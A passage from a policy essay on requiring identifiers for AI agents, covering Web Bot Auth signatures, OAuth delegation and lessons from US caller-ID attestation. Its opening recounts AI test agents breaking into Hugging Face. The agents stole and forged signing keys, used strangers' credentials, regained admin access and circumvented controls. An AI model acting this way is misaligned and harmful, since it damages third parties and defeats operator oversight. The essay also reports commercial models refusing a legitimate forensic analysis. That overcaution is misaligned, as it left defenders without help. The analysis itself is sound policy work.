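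OpenAI did not know either when it contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged odd activity in OpenAI's research systems, with no apparent connection to news of the break-in. The next day OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials in files from an outside storage account that the agents had used, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials after the break-in. Its investigators had also come across the same storage account and the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that the two companies had been investigating the same incident.

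An identifier that reached Hugging Face intact could have saved it about a week of searching, but would have prevented hardly any of the break-in. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions, the last of them on Monday 13 July. Hugging Face reported that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", so the attack was over or nearly over before anybody could have looked up a label. The week still mattered because OpenAI's tests were still running. On 19 July, agents in a separate test used a signing key and code left over from the earlier attack to regain administrator access to Artifactory, which a phone call to OpenAI on the 13th might have prevented.

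The identifier probably would not have arrived intact, though. The agents launched much of the attack from a machine rented by a customer of the cloud company Modal, and they logged in to other services with strangers' credentials. If OpenAI's network had labeled outgoing requests, the label would have reached the rented machine, but that machine then sent new requests of its own. The agents would have had to add the label to those requests themselves, and they were circumventing every other control.

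They could probably have forged an identifier too. During the attack, they stole the key that Artifactory used to sign administrator credentials and made new credentials that the server accepted. At Hugging Face, they also used stolen signing material to forge a token and download a private file. Signed identifiers are a weak safeguard against an agent that is good at stealing keys.

OpenAI also had chances to prevent the intrusion without labeling its agents. On 27 June its staff traced suspicious network scanning to an ExploitGym test, and the on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July they found that agents had taken administrator control of Artifactory. They took the server offline and added new restrictions, but the security tests resumed on 7 July. Until then many test workloads had shared a single Artifactory credential, which probably made it harder to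 tell which agent was doing what. Separate credentials inside the company might have helped more than a public identifier.

The operator's intent puts this incident in the careless group, but the agents behaved more like a wrongdoer's. The 40% in the worked example may therefore be too optimistic for very capable agents, since a law-abiding operator can't guarantee that its agent will keep the label on. The case also shows that identifying an operator may not lead to punishment. OpenAI identified itself publicly, yet on 3 August Schneier was asking why nobody was charging it under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Part of the reason may be that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, believed there was "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

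### What deliberate attackers use

On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the agency attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to ready-made hacking frameworks "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The frameworks are programs that steer a model through an attack, and their developers originally meant them for testing an organisation's own defences. Attackers reportedly used Artex, the framework attracting the most attention, to break into the European Commission in October. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

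This is a problem for a mandate that aims to deter hackers. Someone who runs an open model on their own computer has no vendor to require an identifier or keep an account record. Someone who buys access from an illegal reseller does use a vendor's model, but presumably through an account in another name, so an identifier based on that account leads to the reseller or to whoever lost the account. Attackers therefore already have easy ways to keep t low in the deterrence calculation, and they were using them before any general mandate existed.

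The NCSC's phrase does not establish how many attackers are beyond the reach of account records, because an open model can still run on a company's servers. Chocron and colleagues point out that companies such as OpenRouter and Fireworks AI host open models for paying customers, who have accounts. It is also unclear whether attackers choose open models in order to hide. The NCSC stresses cost, while Mishcon de Reya suggests that the more sophisticated groups may deliberately avoid vendors that monitor their customers. If cost is the main reason, attackers might keep using open models even if those models became less anonymous.

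Attackers who still prefer hosted models would lose something by switching to open ones to evade a mandate, though perhaps not much. Lawfare cites an independent evaluation that compared Kimi 2.5, an open Chinese model released in late January 2026, with two leading closed models released about two months earlier. Kimi was competitive on structured cybersecurity tasks but not as good at discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities. A gap like that is part of what attackers would lose. For routine attacks the loss may be close to zero, and the NCSC found that none of the weaknesses attackers were exploiting was new.

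The NCSC's finding is about attacks, so it does not count against a mandate aimed at careless operators or hijacked agents. A government could reasonably require identifiers to deal with runaway booking agents and accidental spam. Those identifiers would need to reveal less, because an affected service mainly has to reach an operator who is willing to help, often without learning the name of the person the agent works for. Hacking is a poor justification for demanding more, since the NCSC says ordinary good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it has seen.

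### Making unidentified agents suspect

Supporters of a mandate can reply that it can work even if wrongdoers don't comply. A bank robber won't register the getaway car, but police notice a car with no number plates. Likewise, if all honest agents carry identifiers, a service can be wary of any agent without one.

A missing identifier is a useful sign of harm only if almost all honest operators comply. Suppose a service receives 100,000 agent visits, of which 100 are harmful, and 90 of the harmful ones carry no identifier. If 90% of honest agents carry one, 9,990 honest visits also lack it, and fewer than 1% of the unidentified visits are harmful. If 99.9% of honest agents carry one, only about 100 honest visits lack it, and nearly half of the unidentified visits are harmful. A new scheme will start well short of 90%, so services that turn away unidentified agents in its early years will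 mostly be turning away honest ones.

The service must also be able to recognize that its visitor is an agent. An agent that imitates an ordinary browser looks like a person, who has no reason to carry an identifier, whereas an unidentified car is still visibly a car. Unless websites can reliably detect such agents, or demand credentials from people as well, those with the most to hide will have their agents pass as human. Identifiers must also be expensive for wrongdoers to obtain. People resell model access, which suggests that they would soon resell agent credentials too.

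Some honest operators will have good reason to lack an identifier, particularly if only the big vendors can issue one. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack on its servers, the commercial models it first used refused because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open model, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. A rule that treats agents on downloaded models as suspect would affect defenders like these, unless they can get an identifier some other way.

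Finally, the reply works only where an agent has to pass a check. The agents that broke into Hugging Face used real users' credentials and then exploited flaws in how its servers processed datasets. A service suspicious of unidentified agents might have stopped them at login if it had recognised them as agents, but once they were running code on the servers, they did not have to present an identifier.

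## Choosing what the identifier names and how it is checked

A label can name the AI model, the operator, one running copy of the agent, or the principal. The choice affects who receives a complaint and how much a hotel or clinic can learn about the person who sent the agent. Choosing what to identify is harder for an agent than for a car, because software can copy itself in the middle of a job.

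*How to Count AIs* illustrates the difficulty with an opening story set in 2030. A user taps "Yes" when an AI assistant offers to speed up a slow internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model, and works with a group of cheap open-source agents that survey nearby networks. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's access point. The open-source agents no longer exist. An agent identifying itself as a particular build of the assistant approved one of the connections, and nobody admits to running that agent.

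### Four things a label could name

From a model identifier, the FBI would learn which model the agent ran on. That may help someone decide whether to deal with an agent, since some systems are easier to attack than others. But many people use the same model, and Chan and colleagues point out that its copies can behave differently because of their instructions, a malfunction or a hijacking. A website that blocked a model after one bad visit would shut out everyone else who uses it. One agent may also use several models.

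An identifier that names the operator works better when agents are copied. If a travel company's booking agent starts ten sub-agents to compare hotels, all ten can carry the company's identifier, and a complaint about any of them reaches the firm that can switch it off. The company then has to work out from its own logs which of the ten did the damage, and for which customer. The identifier is less helpful when the booking agent hires a sub-agent from another firm, because that sub-agent carries the other firm's identifier, which doesn't lead back to the travel company. Someone who runs an agent on their own computer is their own operator, so the operator identifier identifies them personally.

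Chan and colleagues prefer to identify the instance, which they define by its initial user and its context window (the text the model works from). An investigator could then stop one hijacked session without affecting the company's other customers. However, instances multiply quickly. If the traveller dislikes the agent's fifth reply and asks for another, the new branch counts as a new instance. Both branches share the first four replies, so instructions that a web page planted before the split would compromise both, while instructions planted after it would compromise only one. An investigator would need to know where the branches split. Sub-agents raise the same problem, and Chan and colleagues suggest linking the ID of each "descendant" instance to its "ancestor". Somebody must also keep the records after the instance has ended so that an investigator can find out what the ID referred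 to.

A principal identifier stays the same no matter how often the agent copies itself, changes models or moves to another operator. It identifies a responsible person most directly, but it is also the worst for privacy because everything the person's agents do carries the same label.

| The label names | When the agent copies itself | When it hires another firm's agent | What recipients can link |
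|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Same label | Label may change | Very little, because so many people share it |
| The operator | Same label | Label changes to the other firm's | Visits by all the operator's customers, mixed together |
| The instance | Each copy needs a new label | New label, with a link to the parent | One session, or a whole job if the labels are linked |
| The principal | Same label | Same label, if the other firm passes it on | Everything the person's agents do |

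*How to Count AIs* proposes attaching the identifier to an "A-corp", a company that humans own and AIs run. Each act on the company's behalf would need a digital certificate, and the AI manager holding the certificate could pass limited permissions to other AIs. The certificate would be traceable to the human owners, which would provide "thin" identification. "Thick" identification also requires telling apart AI agents that each have their own stable goals, and the article would leave it to the AIs to group themselves. An AI that controls a company's money would try to share control only with AIs that have the same goals, so each company would come to behave like a single agent.

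This depends on a prediction about how AIs would respond to controlling property, which is a weak basis for a rule today. The thin half of the proposal, an operator label backed by a register of human owners, is more practical.

An operator label is probably enough for accidents caused by careless operators. The operator could add a session number, different for each website, that means nothing to the hotel. If something goes wrong, the hotel gives the number to the travel company, which looks it up.

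### How Web Bot Auth works

The most developed way to check an operator label on the web is a protocol called Web Bot Auth. The internet company Cloudflare proposed it in May 2025, and a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, adopted it on 1 September 2026. The working group's draft, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), is still a work in progress and expires in March 2027, so a law that cited this version would soon be out of date.

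Websites have mostly recognised automated visitors by their user-agent strings and network addresses. Anyone can copy a user-agent string, and many customers of a cloud company may share or inherit the same addresses. Web Bot Auth replaces these with a signature:

1. The travel company publishes the public half of its key pair in a key directory, which is a small file at a fixed location on its website.
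2. For each request, the agent's software chooses which parts to sign, adds the time of signing and an expiry time, and signs them all with the private key.
3. The hotel's software reads the directory's address from the request and fetches the directory over a secure connection. It keeps a copy, so it doesn't have to fetch the file again for every visit.
4. It uses the key identifier, a fingerprint computed from the public key, to pick the right key from the directory. It then checks the signature and the times.

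The hotel may find that the signature is valid, find that it is invalid, or be unable to tell, for instance because the travel company's website is down. Meunier and Major advise websites to keep this last outcome separate from an invalid signature, since a failed fetch is not evidence of forgery.

The agent's identifier is the address of the directory, so the company can change its keys and the hotel will still recognise it. The hotel must also store each key with the address it came from. If it stored keys by fingerprint alone, an attacker could visit once under their own address, so that the hotel stored their key, and then return with a request that named the travel company's address but was signed with the same key. The hotel would find the key in its store, accept the signature and blame the travel company. The company could not notice or prevent this, because the hotel would never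 have fetched the company's directory.

### One signed request, line by line

Suppose the agent books one room at 10:00 UTC on 5 December 2026. This invented request follows the draft's format, with the long strings shortened.

| Part of the request | What it means |
|---|---|
| `POST /bookings` | The agent is submitting a form to the bookings page |
| `Host: hotel.example` | The website it is submitting the form to |
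| `Signature-Agent: sig1="travelco.example"` | Where to find the key directory (a real request gives the full secure web address) |
| `Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "signature-agent";key="sig1")` | What the signature covers: the hotel's domain and the line above |
| `created=1796464800` | The time of signing, in seconds since the start of 1970 |
| `expires=1796464860` | The expiry time, one minute later |
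| `keyid="Qx7f..."` | The fingerprint of the public key |
| `tag="web-bot-auth"` | The signature's purpose, so that software can ignore signatures made for other purposes |
| `Signature: sig1=:mT4k...:` | The signature itself |
| `rooms=1&arrive=2027-03-04` | The booking details, in the body of the request |

To make the signature, the agent's software writes a short text in a fixed format, containing the hotel's domain, the directory's address, and the settings from `created` to `tag`. The hotel's software rebuilds this text from the request it received, and the check fails if any character differs.

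That text does not include the number of rooms or the arrival date. A signature protects only what the signer includes, and this one covers the minimum that the draft allows. The agent can also sign the method (`POST`), the path (`/bookings`) and a digest of the body, but Meunier and Major do not require any of these. They left the body optional because most automated requests only read pages, and because computing a digest would force agents to hold in memory data that they would otherwise send on immediately.

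This matters if someone gets a copy of the request. An encrypted connection should keep strangers from reading it, but a company that filters the hotel's traffic or an employee with access to detailed logs could copy it.

| What the copier tries | Minimum signature | Signature that also covers method, path and body |
|---|---|---|
| Sending the copy to a clinic's website | Fails | Fails |
| Naming another company in `Signature-Agent` | Fails | Fails |
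| Extending the expiry time | Fails | Fails |
| Sending an exact copy to the hotel within the minute | Works, unless the hotel rejects repeats | Works, unless the hotel rejects repeats |
| Changing one room to forty within the minute | Works | Fails |
| Sending the signature to the hotel's cancellation page within the minute | Works | Fails |

The hotel can reject repeats by asking for a nonce, a one-time value that the agent includes in the signature, and refusing any nonce it has already seen. To do this, the hotel has to keep a record of recent nonces and share it among all its servers. The draft recommends that signatures last no more than 24 hours. *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Cloudflare suggests about a minute, because it does not check for repeated nonces. A rule for agents that spend money should require the fuller signature, because the minimum one proves almost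 nothing about what the agent ordered.

A stolen private key is more dangerous than a copied request, because the thief can sign new requests. The draft has no way to revoke a key, so the travel company can only remove it from the directory and wait for each website to refresh its stored copy. The draft's sample directory lets websites keep a copy for a day. If the hotel refreshed its copy at 09:59 and the company removed the key at 10:00, the thief could keep impersonating the company to that hotel for almost 24 hours. The agents that broke into Hugging Face gained administrator-level access in about half that time.

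### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone holding a key published at a certain address signed certain parts of a request. Meunier and Major state that it does not establish who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign, or whether anyone authorised the request. A hijacked agent can also produce valid signatures, so the traveller may never have asked for the booking.

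The signature doesn't name a company either. The hotel knows that the visitor controls `travelco.example`, but it may not know who owns that domain. An operator with a bad reputation can abandon one domain and set up another, and the draft does nothing to prevent this. It is meant for "honest clients that want to be recognised across requests". That suits a mandate aimed at careless operators. A mandate that relies on bans or fines also needs somebody to check which person or company owns each domain, and the checkers may vouch for the wrong people.

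Sub-agents further complicate identification. Meunier and Major give an example in which Alice's agent uses a remote browser, run by someone else, to fetch a page. The agent signs the request, and the browser then adds its own signature, which also covers the agent's. The website can therefore tell that the browser forwarded a request carrying the agent's signature, but not whether Alice's agent authorised the browser to act for it. The draft leaves delegation to a separate specification.

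### Privacy in the draft

Meunier and Major expect the identity behind a signing key to be public, and they advise anyone who wants their agent to stay anonymous to use a different protocol. They warn that a key tied to one person would expose personal information and let websites track or profile that person. A key for a company or a role, such as a news-gathering bot, avoids this.

An earlier version of the draft worded the warning about human keys in the formal terms that standards use for requirements and recommendations. In the September version, the warning is only ordinary advice, so a government could require a separate key for each citizen without breaking the standard.

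The draft also advises against long-lived, globally unique key identifiers unless strictly necessary, and it encourages operators to change their keys. But changing keys does little to prevent tracking, because the directory's address stays the same and websites use it to recognise the agent.

How easily a person can be tracked through their agent's identifier depends on who operates the agent. If the identifier names a large travel company, the traveller is hidden among its other customers. In Meunier and Major's example, Alice's agent publishes its keys at `agent.alice.example`, so every website it visits sees the same personal address. People who run their own agents, perhaps to keep their data away from large companies, would be the easiest to track. A mandate should not require them to use a single public address everywhere, since they could use pairwise pseudonyms, a different one for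 each website, if someone can vouch for them.

### Who signs and who checks

When Staufer and colleagues compiled their index, only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests, but several large companies have since started signing theirs. Google published guidance on its signatures in May 2026, but it calls them experimental, signs only some requests, and advises websites to keep relying mainly on network addresses. Amazon's AgentCore, a cloud service for running agents, signs the browser traffic of its customers' agents. Rijo reports that it signs with the service's own key, although Amazon plans to add keys for individual customers. Until then, the operator of a website that receives a bad request from AgentCore can tell that the agent runs on Amazon's service, but not which customer operates it.

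Meta began signing some requests around 12 October 2026, about three weeks after Amazon complained in court that Meta's Muse assistant did not identify itself. Meta did not announce the change. Jérôme Segura of DataDome, which sells bot detection, noticed the signatures in traffic data on requests from Muse and from one of Meta's web crawlers, and inferred that Meta was running a test (Rijo, 2026, *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test*).

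Lumar's *Web Bot Auth directory* (2026) lists Cloudflare, Vercel and Akamai as checking signatures. These companies handle traffic for many websites, so a small hotel may not have to check signatures itself, but it does have to accept their judgement about which agents are legitimate. Cloudflare, for example, requires operators to register their key directories before it treats their traffic as verified.

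No one has published the share of agent traffic that is signed. In August 2026 Lumar described the protocol as "still niche on the open web". In late October Segura saw only a "relatively small number" of signed requests from Meta, and gave no count or percentage. Pogorelec (2026), in *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta*, reported that Meta accounted for about half of all AI bot traffic in DataDome's data for July to September. Unless Meta's share fell sharply in October, at least roughly half of AI bot traffic was still almost entirely unsigned. The unsigned share is probably much higher, since Google signs only some requests and many smaller operators sign none. DataDome's category also includes crawlers that collect pages for companies, so it covers more than agents running errands for people.

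### Adding the user's permission

An operator's signature does not show whether the traveller consented. Many agents handle this badly by logging in as the user. *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (Darinor, 2026) gives the example of a hijacked agent that exports a customer list from a company's sales system at two in the morning. The system's logs show a permitted export by an employee, with no sign that software did it.

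The usual remedy builds on OAuth, the system that lets someone give an app access to their calendar without sharing their password. When the user agrees, a server issues a token, a string that the app presents to the calendar service. Since 2020, an extension called token exchange has allowed one token to name both the person who delegated a task (`sub`, for subject) and the software that carries it out (`act`, for actor). The service can then record that an agent acted and for whom.

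*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a fuller scheme of this kind, with three credentials. One identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and a delegation token records that the user has authorised the agent to act within certain limits.

In the Lisbon example, the delegation token might permit the agent to book one room for no more than 120 euros a night before the end of the week. If the agent malfunctions and tries to book forty rooms, the hotel can see that the token doesn't permit this and refuse. With Web Bot Auth alone, the hotel would accept the bookings and then complain to the travel company. A delegation credential can therefore prevent some accidents that an operator label only helps to clear up. It also limits what a hijacked agent can do, if services check the limits.

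Permissions can reveal a lot about the person who granted them. A hotel that knows the traveller will pay up to 120 euros has little reason to offer the room for 90. If the token also contains the traveller's real name, the hotel learns more than it needs to take the booking. A rule could let services see only the limits they have to enforce, and let a pseudonym replace the name.

Sub-agents make delegation harder. When the booking agent passes part of the job to another agent, it should not be able to pass on more authority than it has. *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (draft, August 2026) notes that often only the party that issues the tokens enforces this limit, so an outside recipient can't check it from the token alone. If a sub-agent from a second firm arrives with permission to spend 500 euros, the hotel has to trust that someone checked this against the original 120. The hotel may also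 have no prior agreement with either firm, and so no particular reason to accept their tokens.

### What the IETF discussed in November 2026

The IETF took up these problems at its meeting in San Francisco from 14 to 20 November. Flanagan (2026), in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, reports that its OAuth group had spent several online meetings in September asking whether its old assumptions still hold when software acts with less human involvement. In San Francisco the group met jointly with another that works on identity for software running across several systems. Flanagan reports that the two groups discussed how loosely OAuth has treated the difference between a piece of software and one running instance of it. That difference mattered less when each user had one calendar app, but when an agent starts a sub-agent, a service has to decide whether it is dealing with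 a known client or a new one.

A separate session, Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT), considered whether to set up a working group on audit records for agents. The IETF had declined Kühlewind's first request for such a session in July. In that request, Kühlewind (2026) argued that existing logs record separate pieces of what an agent does, with no standard way to connect them across companies. The proposed records would link what the user wanted, the chain of agents that handled the task, the authority each had at the time, and what they did. A related draft from May, *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), is meant to let an auditor reconstruct the whole chain "from user intent to execution".

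Such records would help the FBI in the story of the seventeen copies. They would also be among the most sensitive records that anyone keeps about a person, because they would include reasons as well as actions. The IETF agenda for the AUDIT session listed a ten-minute overview whose topics included privacy and scope, and the difference between logging and auditing. Flanagan worries that someone may be able to piece together all of this information, even though no single participant in a transaction needs all of it. An operator can keep the audit record to itself until an investigator has grounds to ask for it. If the same details travel with each request, every website the agent visits receives a copy.

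## Keeping those who vouch honest: caller ID authentication

If a mandate relies on companies to vouch for who holds an agent's key, some will be careless or will vouch for anyone who pays. The United States has about five years' experience of this problem with telephone calls. Phone companies there must sign the caller's number and grade how much they know about the caller, and the results have been mixed.

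### Why callers could fake their numbers

When someone makes a call, their phone company (the carrier) sends a number with it, and the recipient's carrier displays that number as caller ID. For decades nobody checked the number. This became a serious weakness with internet calling, because customers could often enter any number they liked. Entering a false number is called spoofing, and it lets a scammer appear to be calling from the victim's own bank.

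Some spoofing is harmless, such as when a business shows its main number instead of the one it is calling from. US law therefore bans spoofing only when the caller intends to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value. The ban is hard to enforce when the number on the screen leads to the wrong person.

The technical remedy is a set of standards called STIR/SHAKEN, which Congress required carriers to adopt in a 2019 law. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, enforces it. The FCC's *Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) describes how a signed call works:

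1. The carrier that puts the call onto an internet-based network writes a short token containing its own name, the caller's number and a grade of A, B or C. The grade is called an attestation.
2. It signs the token and attaches it to the message that sets up the call, along with the location of its public key.
3. Any carriers in between pass the token along.
4. The receiving carrier uses the public key to check the signature. It can then feed the result into the software that decides whether to block the call or label it as spam.

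The three grades depend on what the signing carrier knows.

| Attestation | Put the call on the network itself | Can identify its customer | Has verified the customer's link to the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (full) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B (partial) | Yes | Yes | No |
| C (gateway) | Usually not | No | No |

Suppose a travel company's booking agent phones the American sister hotel of the hotel in Lisbon. If the carrier that handles the call also assigned the travel company its number, the call gets an A. If a different carrier assigned the number, the call normally gets a B. A call that enters the country through an international gateway gets a C.

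These grades don't indicate why someone is calling. A scammer who rents a phone number under a company name can properly get an A, because the scammer has the right to use that number. An A on a scam call is false only if the caller had no right to the number or the carrier didn't know its customer. Many statistics about A-level scam calls don't separate proper A grades from false ones.

### Who is allowed to sign

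Carriers need a certificate to sign calls, and an industry body, the Secure Telephone Identity Governance Authority, sets the rules for getting one. A separate administrator gives approved carriers a token, which they exchange for certificates at one of 11 certification authorities. The certificates expire, so carriers must keep showing that they are authorised.

To qualify, a carrier must file a revenue form with the FCC, obtain a company code and appear in the FCC's database of carriers' plans against illegal calls. The FCC notes that none of this shows whether the applicant is a legitimate business. The fee is also low, at $450 for 2026 for the smallest carriers, according to the governance authority's annual report, STI-GA (2026). More than 550 carriers joined in 2025, bringing the total to over 1,900. Most joined after the FCC stopped carriers from signing with someone else's certificate,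 which had made it harder to tell who was vouching.

A fraudster who cannot find a lax carrier can therefore set one up, and a $450 fee and some paperwork add little to the cost. A consultant for the American Bankers Association found that most illegal calls start inside the United States, typically because the callers have set up their own American phone companies. The callers then connect the victim to a call centre abroad.

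### How carriers came to vouch falsely

The best-known false attestation involved robocalls with an AI-generated voice. Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, Steve Kramer arranged thousands of calls that imitated President Biden and urged people not to vote. The caller ID showed the number of a local political operative who had no connection with Kramer. The carrier Lingo Telecom gave 3,978 of these calls an A attestation, relying on its customer's general promise to use only numbers it had a right to use.

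The FCC cites several measurements that suggest Lingo was not unusual, although they vary in how much they prove:

- Numeracle, a caller-identity company, reported that 48% of illegal calls carried an A. Some of those callers may have been using their own numbers.
- The American Bankers Association analysed 12,900 calls that spoofed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers. More than half had an A or a B. The A's must have been wrong, but a carrier can properly give a B without verifying the number.
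- The analytics company Transaction Network Services (TNS) looked at calls from invalid numbers in the first half of 2025. Certain top-tier carriers gave an A to about 8% of theirs, and other carriers gave one to 57%.

TNS's figures are the clearest evidence of false vouching, because no customer can have a right to an invalid number. They also help show what causes improper attestations, a question on which the FCC contradicts itself. It calls a lack of specific rules "the primary cause", then says in the next paragraph that the main driver is dishonest carriers. Vague rules could explain why a carrier gives an A to a customer who brings a number from elsewhere, but not why it gives an A for an invalid number. In that case, the carrier either didn't check the number or didn't care that it was invalid.

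Carriers have a financial reason not to check callers. Numeracle told the FCC that carriers earn money from the volume of calls they originate, whether or not the callers are honest. The designers of STIR/SHAKEN expected reputation to counter this, since receiving carriers could learn whose signatures to distrust. The standard even lets each carrier decide what counts as a legitimate right to a number.

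Carriers that make improper attestations have also had little to fear from the governance authority, STI-GA. It reports that in 2025 it revoked the tokens of 99 carriers for unpaid fees and another 99 for missing revenue data. Seven more faced revocation after the FCC deleted their database entries. But STI-GA told FCC staff that it had never permanently revoked a token on its own initiative except for unpaid fees or missing data. It had acted when the FCC took enforcement action, and it had contacted some carriers about improper attestations, but those carriers fixed the problem and kept or regained their tokens. To the FCC's knowledge, no certification authority has been suspended or removed.

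The worst carriers are not especially hard to find. ZipDX, a telecoms company that studies robocalls, told the FCC that 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal calls it analysed. But knowing which carriers vouched falsely is of little use if others keep accepting their calls. Carriers kept accepting calls from SK Teleco, for example, despite repeated notices that it was a source of scam robocalls.

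### How much an A is worth

The most recent figures come from TransNexus, a company that sells call-signing and robocall-blocking software. Its data cover calls received by hundreds of carriers that use its products, so they may not represent the whole country. *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) reports that 54.8% of calls still had a signature when they arrived. Robocalls made up 1.6% of A-level calls, 3.8% of B-level calls, 7.8% of C-level calls and 3.2% of "all calls".

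If 3.2% of calls are robocalls, the odds against any given call being one are about 30 to 1. For an A-level call they are about 60 to 1, so an A roughly halves the odds of a robocall. Blocking software can use that difference, but it doesn't give a person reason to trust the caller.

TransNexus doesn't define "all calls", but its description of the data suggests that it means signed calls. The shares of calls with an A (33.8%), a B (5.7%) and a C (8.0%) add up to 47.5%, not 54.8%, and TransNexus doesn't explain the gap. Weighting the three robocall rates by those shares gives an average of 2.9%, close enough to 3.2% that a call with an A is still roughly half as likely as the average call to be a robocall. TransNexus doesn't state how many of these robocalls were illegal. Some robocalls, such as appointment reminders, are legal.

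Applied to 10,000 arriving calls, the percentages give these numbers:

| Attestation | Calls | Robocalls | Other calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3,380 | 54 | 3,326 |
| B | 570 | 22 | 548 |
| C | 800 | 62 | 738 |

A-level calls have the lowest robocall rate, but they account for 39% of the robocalls in the table because so many calls get an A. A low grade is also not a good reason to block a call, because blocking every C-level call would stop 738 other calls along with 62 robocalls.

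TransNexus also tracks the ten carriers with the highest share of robocalls among the calls they sign. In August, 71% of the calls they signed had an A, the same share as among all graded calls in the table. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from July 2026* (2026) reports that they gave an A to 98.6% of their calls that month, compared with about 70% for all graded calls. An A from one of these carriers is therefore no reassurance. Receiving carriers can probably learn more from the signer's name than from the grade.

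### Calls that lose their signatures

Older telephone networks cannot carry the token, so a call that crosses one anywhere along its route loses its signature, even if the carriers at both ends have modern equipment. In comments for the FCC's 2025 triennial report on STIR/SHAKEN, eight respondents raised this problem and five raised improper A-level attestations, according to TransNexus' *Comments on STIR/SHAKEN efficacy*.

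The losses are concentrated among smaller carriers. TNS (2026) found that 85% of traffic between the largest US carriers was signed in 2025, compared with 17.5% of traffic between smaller ones. TransNexus told the FCC that the share of calls arriving with a signature fell from 49% in October 2024 to 38% in September 2025. But it reported 54.8% for August 2026, its highest figure in over five years of tracking.

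Some signatures may be removed deliberately. The trade association ACA International and others told the FCC that scammers route calls over old connections to remove the signatures and make blocking less likely. A carrier that routes calls this way can sign every one, truthfully claim to follow the rules, and still be hard to identify at the other end. The receiving carrier can't refuse all unsigned calls, because so many legitimate calls also arrive unsigned.

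Fraudsters can also get a valid signature without help from a dishonest carrier. A SIM box holds many mobile SIM cards and sends calls through them, so the calls seem to come from ordinary subscribers. TNS reports that such calls can get an A attestation. The mobile carrier may be telling the truth about whose number it is, even though the subscriber is using a SIM box.

### What signatures have achieved

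The strongest argument for signatures is that they help investigators trace calls. The Industry Traceback Group, an industry consortium, traces a suspicious call by asking the carrier that delivered it which carrier it came from, then asking that carrier the same question, until it reaches the source or a dead end. According to the FCC's *Report to Congress on Robocalls* (2025), each step once required a separate subpoena. Since January 2024, carriers have had to answer within 24 hours. The group began 3,606 traces in 2024.

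A signature identifies the originating carrier, so investigators can skip the steps in between. ZipDX found that the originating carrier had signed the call in about 65% of traces. Even with a signature, the trace leads only to a carrier, which must look up its customer. If that customer is a reseller, it must look up its own customer too.

Signatures may also have reduced spoofing. Large carriers began signing calls in 2021. The FCC publishes the number of complaints it receives about different kinds of unwanted calls.

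| Subject of complaint | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 | Change, 2021 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofed caller ID | 57,075 | 31,594 | 29,180 | −49% |
| Sales calls to numbers on the Do Not Call list | 97,677 | 57,917 | 73,028 | −25% |
| Robocalls and junk faxes | 46,189 | 31,042 | 33,137 | −28% |

Complaints about spoofing fell the most, and they kept falling in 2024 while the others rose. We would expect this if signatures made spoofing harder without making unwanted calls much rarer. But the evidence is weak, because most people don't complain, many can't tell that a number is spoofed, and one complaint can count in several rows. Spoofing plausibly fell most between large carriers, where a high share of traffic is signed, but the figures can't confirm this because they don't separate large carriers from small ones.

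There is little sign that illegal calls have fallen overall. TMCnet's *Robocalls Aren't Going Away* (2025) reports 18.9 billion robocalls in the first four months of 2025, nearly 12% more than in 2024, though that count may include legal ones. Americans reported losing $948 million to phone fraud in 2024. Scammers may have responded to signatures by renting real numbers instead of faking them. The FCC doesn't seem to know how signatures have affected illegal calls, since it asks the public in its 2026 proposal what data could measure the effect.

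### What the FCC proposes

The FCC's triennial report had already acknowledged improper attestations and warned that trust in signatures breaks down when carriers apply the system inconsistently. The May 2026 proposal, known as FCC 26-32, would make carriers answer for what they sign. Its rules would take effect at least 12 months after the FCC publishes a final version. The main changes are these:

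- Carriers could give an A only on firmer evidence that the customer has a right to the number. They could rely on having assigned the number themselves, or on a certificate from the carrier that did. A general promise like the one Lingo accepted would not be enough.
- The governance authority would have to investigate applicants' owners, addresses and legal history before letting them sign. It would also have to act on evidence from any source and remove violators permanently.
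- Carriers would have to vet the companies that send them calls and stop serving those that send illegal ones.
- Carriers could not deliberately route calls over networks that remove signatures. They would have to block unsigned calls that reach them directly over internet-based connections, except emergency calls and calls from abroad that arrive at a gateway.
- The starting fine would be $1,000 per call for an improper attestation and $2,500 per call for a failure to vet.

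The proposal would also make resellers grade their own customers' calls, which Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes would bring new duties for resellers and call-centre platforms. They know the caller better than the large carrier behind them does, but that carrier might have to sign an A grade it cannot check. The FCC asks whether this is a valid concern. It seems to be, unless the signature also shows who chose the grade.

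Stricter grading can hurt honest callers. Convo, which relays video calls for deaf people who use sign language, told the FCC that its carrier planned to give its users' calls a C. Convo fears that grade will lead other carriers to block the calls or label them as spam. It says it is not eligible for its own signing token. The FCC is considering an automatic A for such services, but asks whether criminals could exploit the exception.

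### What to copy for agents, and what to change

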